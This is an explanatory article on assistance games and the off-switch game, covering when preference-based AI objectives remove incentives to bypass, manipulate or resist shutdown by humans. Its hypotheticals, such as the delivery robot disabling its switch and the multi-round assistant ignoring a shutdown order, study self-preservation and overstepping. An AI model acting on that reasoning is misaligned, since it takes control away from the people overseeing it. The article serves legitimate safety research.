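# Do AI objectives defined through human preferences remove incentives to bypass or manipulate humans?

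## What does it mean to define an AI's objective through human preferences?

Engineers usually build an artificial intelligence by specifying an objective, and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well on it. With a preference-based objective, the machine's job is to bring about what people want, but nobody gives it a full account of what that is, so it has to infer the rest from what people do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea its best-known mathematical form, a game in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows. Researchers now mostly call this an assistance game. It appeals to people who worry about powerful AI because a machine that depends on people to find out what its goal is may have less reason to bypass or manipulate them.

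### The trouble with a fixed goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, calls the usual design the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that this model is a mistake. Defining rationality as the pursuit of one's objectives makes sense for humans, whose objectives are their own, but a machine's objective comes from somebody else, who has very little chance of writing it down completely and correctly once the machine leaves the laboratory. In a common example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

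A fixed objective gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off, even when they need to do so to limit the harm from a bad objective and try again. Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves its off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan unless the effort involved takes more than 0.1 off the expected score, and for a capable machine it may take off almost nothing. This result doesn't depend on a fear of death or on whether the person had a good reason to press the button, since the score only counts parcels.

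Here, as in that calculation, an AI has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises the expected value of the objective it maximises, regardless of its internal workings. To *bypass* people is to act without their decision or against it, as the delivery robot does when it disables the switch. To *manipulate* them is to change what they believe, want or report in ways they would not endorse. This rough definition of manipulation is enough for now, but writers on the subject use several competing ones, and the differences start to matter once preferences themselves can change.

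Russell's usual example of manipulation is social media. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that an algorithm with the long-run objective of maximising clicks will learn to make its users more predictable clickers, when it was supposed to find them things they like. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote in 2019, so the example is better read as an illustration of the incentive than as a measurement of its effect. A user whose tastes have narrowed is easier to serve, and a count of clicks does not penalise the narrowing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, made a related point on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that a company like Facebook measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

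### Three objectives that sound alike

Telling a machine to do what people want can mean giving it any of at least three objectives, which differ in the incentives they create to bypass or manipulate people.

One way to define an AI's objective through human preferences is to have it maximise the approval that people express. The familiar technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. In a common version, people compare two outputs and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) adjusts the first model until its outputs score well on those predictions. Under this kind of objective, anything that raises the ratings counts as success, and a rating given by mistake counts as much as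 a considered one.

Another way to define an AI's objective through human preferences is *reward learning*. The system first learns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much people want it. It then acts to maximise the function it has learned, without revising it further.

In *assistance*, the system aims to satisfy what people really want, treats that as unknown, and keeps learning about it while it acts. A rating is useful to the system only as evidence of what the person wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) take this to be the main safety advantage over RLHF. They write that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true hidden reward and not on the feedback. Within the game, this is true almost by definition, at least for deception meant only to get a better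 rating. But a trained system may not have the objective that the game assigns to it, and deception might still be useful in some other way.

RLHF is hard to classify. It fits a reward function and then maximises it, which looks like reward learning, but if the fitted function predicts what raters will say, maximising it amounts to maximising approval. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), also distinguished how a system is trained from what it does once trained. Developers can use human feedback to train a system that behaves like a reward learner or one that behaves like an assistant. The three objectives describe what a system pursues when it acts, so knowing that a system was trained with RLHF isn't enough to tell which of them it has.

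Shah et al. illustrate the difference between reward learning and assistance with an example. Alice wants a pie, but she is at the office where her robot cannot reach her, and it does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three. An assistant can plan to make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then add it. A reward learner cannot express that plan, because it asks questions only in a learning stage that ends before it starts acting.

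Merging the stages also changes which questions the AI asks. A household robot whose only task is to learn Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would prefer to hide if aliens landed from Mars, since all three answers reveal something about her preferences. An assistant plans its actions and questions together, so it wouldn't ask about the aliens unless a landing became a real possibility. It can also learn without asking, by watching Alice go about her day.

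Shah and his co-authors prove a limit to his claim. Assistance and reward learning are equivalent if all the communication happens in one phase and all the acting in a second. Assistance has an advantage only when the two overlap, because the system can then act now while expecting to learn more later. The arguments about control also rely mainly on that expectation.

### Russell's three principles and the formal game

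In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell summarised the assistance idea in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

Russell uses both "preferences" and "behaviour" broadly. A person's preferences are how they would rank gambles over entire futures. Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests and permissions, but also inaction, and even the objects and institutions that people have built. Typing a sentence into a chat window therefore counts as behaviour, as does not getting up to stop the robot.

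Russell points out that the second principle, the machine's initial uncertainty about human preferences, changes nothing by itself. Suppose a machine gives equal odds to two objectives and will never learn more about which is right. Its best course is to maximise their average, so it acts exactly like a machine with that average as its fixed objective. Uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can still get more evidence. For Russell, the real departure from the standard model is therefore that information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running.

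The assistance game turns the principles into mathematics. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of planning in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state with some probability. The extension adds a second player and hides the reward from that player. In the notation used here (the 2016 paper calls the assistant a robot), a game consists of:

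- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A_H and A_A, the actions open to the human and to the assistant;
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- Θ, the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ, the quantity that fixes what the human wants;
- R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), a single reward function that both players share;
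- P₀, the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ. The assistant doesn't. At each step both players see the current state, each picks an action, each sees what the other picked, and both score the same reward R. Each player's policy, its rule for choosing actions, aims at the expected discounted sum

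E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

In an assistance game, the assistant's policy takes as input the history of states and actions, but not the rewards. Because the assistant never observes its rewards, it has to rely on the human's actions, which carry information about θ. A system that maximises a reward signal it observes can gain by tampering with that signal, but an assistance game gives the assistant no such signal to tamper with.

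The set-up resembles what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the assistant, unlike the employee, has no interests except the human's. Any misalignment in the game therefore comes from what the assistant doesn't know.

### Teaching and learning without instructions

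Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though the definition requires neither. The human's reward depends on what the assistant's actions produce, and a better-informed assistant produces better results, so it can be worth some effort now to inform it. The assistant's reward depends on θ, which it cannot observe, so learning about θ improves its later choices. It will seek information only as long as the information is worth the effort of getting it. For the same reason, an assistant can have reason to let a person switch it off, since the person's attempt is itself informative, though this holds only under conditions that need proving.

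Computing the best way to play is generally very hard in games where several players act on different private information. These games are called decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, and general algorithms for solving them take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem in the worst case. Assistance games avoid this difficulty because the only private information is θ, a single quantity that only the human sees and that never changes.

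Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything the players see in common but doesn't see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". With a single planner and a single kind of hidden information, the problem becomes an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the textbook model of planning under uncertainty. The planner in a POMDP keeps a probability distribution over whatever it cannot see and chooses actions both for their reward and for what they will reveal. Here, the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. It also follows that there is an optimal way to play in which the assistant chooses each action using only the current state and its current probability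 distribution over θ.

The coordinator's problem is hard because it chooses among whole rules, each of which assigns a human action to every possible value of θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, it must consider 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules at every step. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) further exploits the structure of the game to reduce the computation to roughly that required for a POMDP of similar size. POMDPs are also hard to solve, so the problem becomes easier but remains difficult.

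The more serious reservation is that engineers can program the assistant's policy, but nobody can program the human's. An optimal pair of policies is the best that the two players could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) states that a fixed joint policy for both players is infeasible in reality.

### The paperclip game

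The smallest example in the 2016 paper shows the mechanism and can be solved by hand. A human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. The assistant starts with a uniform prior, which means it treats every value of θ as equally likely.

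Suppose first that the human ignores the assistant and makes whatever is immediately worth most to her. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1. She makes staples if θ is below 0.5 and paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is sensible only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options are worth 1.

An assistant that expects this behaviour will get no more evidence after her move, so Russell's averaging argument applies and it acts as if θ equalled the mean of its remaining distribution. If she makes two staples, the assistant concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, because they are worth 67.5 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch. By symmetry, if she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each,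 because that batch is worth 50 and a batch of 90 only 45.

If the assistant couldn't learn from a move by the human, it would act on the prior mean of 0.5 and produce a mixed batch worth 50. Watching her make two small objects raises the average value of its output to 67.5.

But the human can foresee all this, and her own two items are few compared with the assistant's output, so she is in effect choosing between three totals.

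| Human makes | Assistant then makes | Total value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, so when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. It is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), so when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. Her choice therefore now switches at about 0.446 and 0.554 instead of at 0.5.

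When θ = 0.49, a human who thinks only of the present makes two staples, worth 1.02, and then receives 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own work but receives a mixed batch worth 50, for a total of 51. She makes the slightly worse pair because the assistant will infer from it that she cares about both roughly equally. An isolated human would almost never have reason to make one of each, but with the assistant she does best by making it for about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ.

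The assistant's replies are still its best ones after she changes her behaviour. Two staples now imply a θ between 0 and 0.446, which makes 90 staples an even better reply, and one of each still implies a mean of 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair of policies a pedagogic equilibrium. The players end up communicating with three signals, although nobody gave them a code and the reward function has no term for communication.

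Averaged over all values of θ, the human who signals to the assistant gets about 69.27 and the human who ignores it gets 69, an improvement of under half a per cent. The example proves only that in some games a human does better by departing from straightforward expert behaviour. Evidence on the size of the effect comes from the paper's experiment, in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to move about alone from a random starting point. The location of the reward depended on three landmarks in one version and ten in another. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an "instructive" one also visited the other good areas to show the robot where they were. Over 500 random reward settings, instructive demonstrations cut the robot's average loss, relative to a robot that knew the true reward, from 11.3 to 0.2 with three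 landmarks and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. The robot ran the same learning algorithm throughout, so the improvement came from the teaching. But the teacher was a program with a model of the robot it was teaching, which human teachers usually lack.

A follow-up study varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot did best when it expected a noisily rational human, one who usually picks the better option and errs more often when less is at stake. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfection also struggles to identify the right reward function, because many reward functions predict the same perfect route.

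A signal about human preferences works only if the human and the assistant interpret it the same way. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which the assistant will later have to choose whether to cross lava. Half of the possible humans like lava exactly as much as the other half dislike it. Nothing in the training ground itself reveals which kind of human is present, but it has more than one equally good route. If the human picks among those routes at random, the assistant learns nothing about lava and has to guess, and neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone. If they share a convention in which one route means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad", the assistant chooses correctly every time. If only one of them reverses the convention, it chooses wrongly every time. On the AXRP podcast, he described such arbitrary codes as highly informative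 and incredibly brittle, and said that they turn a preference specification problem into "a preference specification specification problem". Plain demonstration conveys less information, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and their mistakes tend to be small when the stakes are large.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

The "inverse reinforcement learning" in the 2016 title goes back to work by Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. In the years before large language models, this suggested a plan for aligning AI through large-scale reward learning, which the researcher Lawrence Chan sketches in his retrospective *Post mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The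 plan was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer from it a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise that function. Chan recalls that people saw many problems with the plan at the time, and the 2016 paper was a response to some of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) identify two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its objective. First, a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that she wants coffee, and simply adopts the reward function it has inferred, will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of satisfying the *human's* reward. The second flaw is more fundamental: inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Brewing a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee, and a person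 who knows that a robot is learning from her will slow down, explain things and show it where the spare beans are. An earlier model of assistance with hidden goals also included a helper and a person, but treated the person as part of the environment. The 2016 paper models the person as a player, which is why its solutions include teaching.

"Assistance games" has largely replaced the longer name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), a workshop paper about machines that serve several people, uses the newer name as its main term and gives the older one in brackets as an alias. Russell uses the two names for the same thing, while Hadfield-Menell uses "assistance games" for a broader family whose simplest member is the original 2016 game. He also claims less for the family than some of its admirers do. He told the AXRP podcast that assistance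 games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building the AI systems of 2021 as solutions to one would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the inference methods of the day could not track the kind of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need.

He also acknowledged that the 2016 game depends on assuming that θ never changes and that the human knows it from the start. Each assumption is plausible, but under a different reading of θ. If θ is what would really be good for a person, in a moral philosopher's sense, it may never change, but it would be odd to assume that she can simply observe it. If θ is how she feels from day to day, she can observe it, but it changes. Later work has relaxed both assumptions. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and two co-authors studied a human who learns her own preferences by trying things, like someone new to tea and coffee whose first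 order is little evidence of what she will turn out to like. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ differ between rounds, provided that nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The paper also proves that if θ can instead change in response to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help.

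## When does uncertainty about preferences make an AI accept being switched off?

If somebody reaches for an assistant's off switch, that is evidence that the assistant is about to do something they don't want. An assistant whose only aim is to satisfy their preferences may therefore have reason not to disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem based on this idea for a one-round assistance game small enough to solve on paper. The theorem is correct, and most of the argument since then has been about its assumptions, chiefly that the human never misjudges a proposal and that asking her has no downside.

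### The game and the theorem

The assistant has one action available, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human, and U can be negative. She knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- wait, which means telling the human what it proposes and letting her either allow the action (worth U) or switch the assistant off (worth 0).

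Acting at once includes disabling the off switch and anything else that leaves the human without a say. Giving shutdown the value 0 only sets the zero point of the scale, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing.

An assistant that couldn't wait would act if U were positive on average and switch itself off otherwise, for an expected value of max{E[U], 0}. The quantity Δ is what waiting adds to that:

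Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If Δ is positive, the assistant has an incentive to defer. If Δ is negative, it does better to bypass her or to shut down without asking.

Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. Δ is then never negative. If the assistant assigns some probability to both benefit and harm from the action, Δ is strictly positive, so waiting is better than either alternative.

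The proof considers two cases. If the action is beneficial, the human allows it, and waiting brings the same result as acting. If it is harmful, she stops it, and waiting brings 0 instead of a loss. So waiting is never worse than acting. It is also never worse than switching off, which brings 0, because she allows the action only when it is worth at least 0. Δ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options, is the smaller of the expected harm her refusal prevents and the expected benefit her permission preserves. Both are positive whenever the assistant is unsure whether the action is beneficial or harmful.

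Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. A doctor who can run a free and harmless test before operating can't expect to do worse by looking at the result, because the result either leaves her plan unchanged or saves her from a mistake. In the off-switch game, the human's reply serves as the test. It reveals only whether U is positive or negative, which is all the assistant needs to know. Russell makes the same comparison in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* and summarizes the theorem as "it's in the robot's interest to allow it".

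Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3.

| Option | If the action is beneficial (0.7) | If it is harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and waiting is worth 7, so Δ = 6. An assistant that had to choose alone would act, because the action is good on average. When it can wait for the human, it defers because the human can tell the good case from the bad one.

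The theorem holds however confident the assistant is, but the incentive shrinks fast as confidence grows. If the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, Δ is about 0.83. With a standard deviation of 5, the action has only about a 2 per cent chance of being harmful, and Δ is about 0.04. This incentive is still positive, but almost anything the game leaves out could outweigh it.

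### Why the human can't be random

The proof relies on the human's decision depending on the action's value, U. Suppose she ignores U and allows the action with some fixed probability q. Waiting is then worth q × E[U], which can't exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. In the example, letting a fair coin decide is worth 0.5, half as much as acting. For an assistant that models people this way, as a part of its surroundings that sometimes interrupts it, the off switch is a hazard like lightning. The delivery robot that disabled its switch modeled the people around it this way.

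The incentive also disappears if the assistant already knows U. A rational human will then make the same choice the assistant would have made, so Δ is 0 and waiting is neither better nor worse than the best alternative. If she might choose wrongly, waiting is worse. The assistant therefore has an incentive to wait only if it is uncertain about her preferences and her choices reveal them, and its uncertainty tends to shrink as it learns.

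### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human in the example gives the wrong answer with probability p, whatever the action is worth. A beneficial action then goes ahead with probability 1 − p, which adds 7(1 − p) to the value of waiting. A harmful one goes ahead with probability p, which subtracts 6p. Waiting is therefore worth 7 − 13p, which is better than acting without waiting if p is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent.

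That allowance is generous because of the numbers in the example. For simple errors like these, the limit on p is the Δ for a rational human divided by the average absolute value of U. When the assistant has no idea whether to act, the limit is one half, so it will defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. As the assistant becomes more certain, the limit falls towards zero, and it will defer only to a nearly perfect judge.

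People are presumably more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the noisily rational human, who allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

She is rational when β is close to 0 and chooses almost at random when it is very large. With β = 10 in the example, she wrongly rejects the beneficial action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one, where the stakes are twice as high, only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4. It remains better than acting until β reaches about 95, when she gets both cases wrong nearly half the time.

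If the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The factor E[π′(U)] measures how steeply the chance of her permission rises as the action gets better, so it roughly measures how well she chooses. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The subtracted term is the expected loss from her interventions if they were unrelated to U, and only this term remains when the human chooses at random. The assistant waits only if its uncertainty, multiplied by the quality of her choices, exceeds that loss.

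"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch gives it almost no information about the driving, so Δ, the car's incentive to let itself be switched off, is negative. Few people would want the car to defer here, so a negative Δ isn't always a failure. But Δ would also be negative if an AI assistant wrongly judged a competent adult to be as unreliable as a toddler.

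Bell curves and noisy rationality are convenient assumptions, and the result doesn't depend on them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers settle the assistant's choice for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They are the probability that the action is beneficial, its average value if it is beneficial, its average value if it is harmful, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of the two cases. Write f for the share of beneficial actions that she wrongly rejects and c for the share of harmful ones that she catches. In the example, waiting is worth

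7(1 − f) − 6(1 − c),

which beats acting whenever 6c is greater than 7f.

The two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If the human never rejects a beneficial action but catches only one harmful action in ten, waiting is worth 1.6 and the assistant still defers. Letting a harmful action through never makes waiting worse than acting, because the assistant would have gone ahead anyway. Wrongful refusals are what put it off. Even so, a human who catches every harmful action can wrongly reject 85 per cent of the beneficial ones before the assistant would rather go ahead alone. (For an assistant that would otherwise switch itself off, the roles are reversed, and wrongful permissions are the problem.)

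Waiting for the human's decision and acting without it lead to different results only when the human says no. So waiting is better exactly when the assistant would expect the action to do harm after hearing that refusal. If a refusal wouldn't change its mind about acting, the assistant has no reason to defer.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, and that the assistant in their model never learns about her preferences. The objection about irrationality does not affect the calculation, because when only two replies are available, a person who errs has picked the worse one, whatever her reasons. The missing learning is a real gap, which Benavoli and colleagues fill by having the human first reveal some choices, such as between risotto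 recipes with different amounts of butter. The assistant estimates her tastes from these choices and then decides whether to try a new recipe, leave things alone or defer.

As in the original results, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers to a fallible human, and one with uncertainty defers only if it expects a better result from deferring than from deciding itself. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant saw 30 noisy choices and then had to decide whether to defer. When it kept only its single best estimate of the human's preferences, it never deferred. Three methods that kept a range of possible preferences sometimes deferred, and their decisions were similar. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't estimate preferences with models that give a point prediction and no measure of uncertainty, which is how they describe standard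 neural networks.

A person can also look more error-prone than she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people who have to choose between options they cannot compare. Such a person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. An assistant that assumes she can always rank them takes the reversal for a mistake, and so has less reason to defer to her. This has some practical importance because developers who collect preference data for language models usually make people choose which response is better.

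### What obedience costs

An assistant that always obeys a human will also carry out her mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how much worse off this leaves her. In each round of the paper's model, the human orders an action and the assistant decides whether to carry it out, using all her orders so far to estimate her preferences. The paper proves that the best possible assistant obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. With any other human, it does better by sometimes disobeying, because many past orders can be better evidence of what she wants than the latest one. For example, if someone who has ordered decaf every evening for a year asks for an espresso tonight, she may have misspoken rather than changed her mind.

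In the simulations, each order was a choice among ten actions that differed on ten features. As the assistant learned what the human wanted, it earned more for her than blind obedience would have and obeyed her less, until it followed her orders only when she had chosen the best action. More error-prone humans eventually gained more from a disobedient assistant, but the gain took longer to appear because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

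All this assumes that the assistant correctly models what the human might want. When Milli and colleagues removed features that the human cared about from the assistant's model, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than an assistant that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. As a safeguard, they suggest that the assistant obey its first ten orders regardless and check, for each one, whether an estimate of the human's preferences based on that order alone would have recommended the same action. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something and the assistant should keep obeying.

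Milli and colleagues advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible, but it is a concession, because the appeal of the off-switch game was that deference followed from the assistant's objective. The additional obedience they recommend doesn't follow from that objective, so designers would have to put it in.

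A designer could strengthen an assistant's incentive to wait for human approval by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer programs an assistant for customers whose exact tastes are unknown. Inflating the assistant's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait. But the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point the value fell, and it fell more steeply when the assistant had more actions to choose from. An assistant with no information about its customer's preferences will ask for permission, but it can't identify which actions are worth proposing.

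### More than one round

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an assistant that shuts down loses no future value. Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1, but doesn't know which is which. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the perfectly rational human tells it to shut down.

The assistant correctly concludes from the human's reply that this action isn't worth doing. In a one-round game, it would then have no reason to stay on. But 99 rounds remain, and the other action may be good. The assistant gets 0 if it obeys, whereas it gets a total of 99 if it ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in round two, which the human approves. The best policy is therefore to ignore the shutdown order, even though the human never makes a mistake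 and asking her questions carries no penalty.

This disobedience is fairly mild, since the assistant drops the action she rejected and proposes another. It arises because the human can reject a proposal only by pressing a button that also means "stop for good". Giving her a third reply, "wait", fixes this. A rational human then says "wait" when she dislikes this proposal but might like another. She orders a shutdown only if nothing the assistant could do is worth having, in which case it has nothing to gain by staying on.

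The repair is demanding because she has to judge everything the assistant might propose later as well as the action in front of her. If a shutdown order could be a mistake, the problem returns in a stronger form. Sitting idle and asking again has no downside in this game, so even a tiny chance that she pressed the wrong button makes it worthwhile for the assistant to stay on and check.

Mistakes also become more likely as plans get longer, because a plan with many steps and branches is harder for the human to assess than a single action. The human could limit these mistakes by approving only plans in which the assistant proposes each small step separately, but the assistant would then have to ask 100 questions over 100 rounds.

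### The cost of asking

Questions take up people's time. In the +10/−20 example, if the lost time is worth more than 6, the question isn't worth asking even if the human is always right. If it is worth 3, the highest error rate at which the assistant still asks falls from 46 per cent to 23. Benavoli and colleagues show that when an assistant is certain of the human's preferences, any loss from communicating ends deference, even to a rational human, because deferring would otherwise be exactly as good as not deferring. In their model, the loss comes from the human's messages to the assistant, and they conclude that a human who values the off switch shouldn't count those messages as a loss.

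*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates when a robot that has failed at a task should attempt a repair and when it should first ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, trying a wrong one first adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person's answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, useless 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80 per cent of the time, the average penalty is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The break-even accuracy is 59 per cent, below which the robot should ask. This threshold rises to 82 per cent if the penalty for a question is only 1, and falls to 24 per cent if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

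High stakes, however, can make it worthwhile for an AI to check with a human before acting. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that knows its next move will topple a loaded shelf. The accident would be worth −840 to an operator who puts safety first, and asking her a question carries a penalty of 100. Asking is worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that she is that kind of operator is more than 100/840, or about 0.12. This assumes that she takes the question as a warning, since she can't inspect the shelf herself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the AI and the human see different things, the AI's best choice can be not to defer, even if the human is rational.

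When one person oversees several AI agents, a question from one agent also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack some information and can search for it in old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. How unsure an agent is doesn't by itself settle when it should ask. If it has plenty of other work, it may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while the person answers. The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting, so no priority score calculated for each agent separately is optimal. Wang and colleagues designed a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and it cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The agents' questions are about missing specifications, not shutdown, but each one takes up the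 same person's limited attention.

An assistant that asked before picking up every mug would be safe but nearly useless, so a good one will sometimes act without asking. The off-switch game treats this as bypassing the human, just like disabling the switch. In practice the two are quite different, because an assistant that washes up unprompted but stops when told to isn't the kind people worried about. Asking also takes up a person's attention, while leaving a working switch in place does not. The demand on attention is therefore a good reason to expect an assistant to ask fewer questions, but a much weaker reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

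Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the assistant had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for deference. In the +10/−20 example, an assistant that could learn the true value of U with no loss of utility would get 7 by disabling the switch and learning U, the same as by waiting for a rational human. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting yields only 5.7, so the assistant does better by disabling the switch.

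### Is off-switching guaranteed?

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an assistant might not defer to humans even when it is uncertain about their preferences.

An AI that is uncertain about human preferences may still resist being switched off, because it may not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or work with beliefs too vague for exact probabilities, and agents that follow them sometimes turn down free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that an advanced AI would take this into account, and that any chance of updating wrongly makes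 it rational to refuse information in some situation.

This argument doesn't affect the original theorem. With a rational human, waiting is at least as good as both acting and switching off in every possible case, as the rows of the table show. An agent doesn't need to maximise expected utility to prefer such an option. It also doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly, because waiting commits it to the human's answer. Neth grants in a footnote that the worry about information arises when the assistant keeps the final decision after hearing from the human. That is a different game, but the argument still matters because a real system may well work that way.

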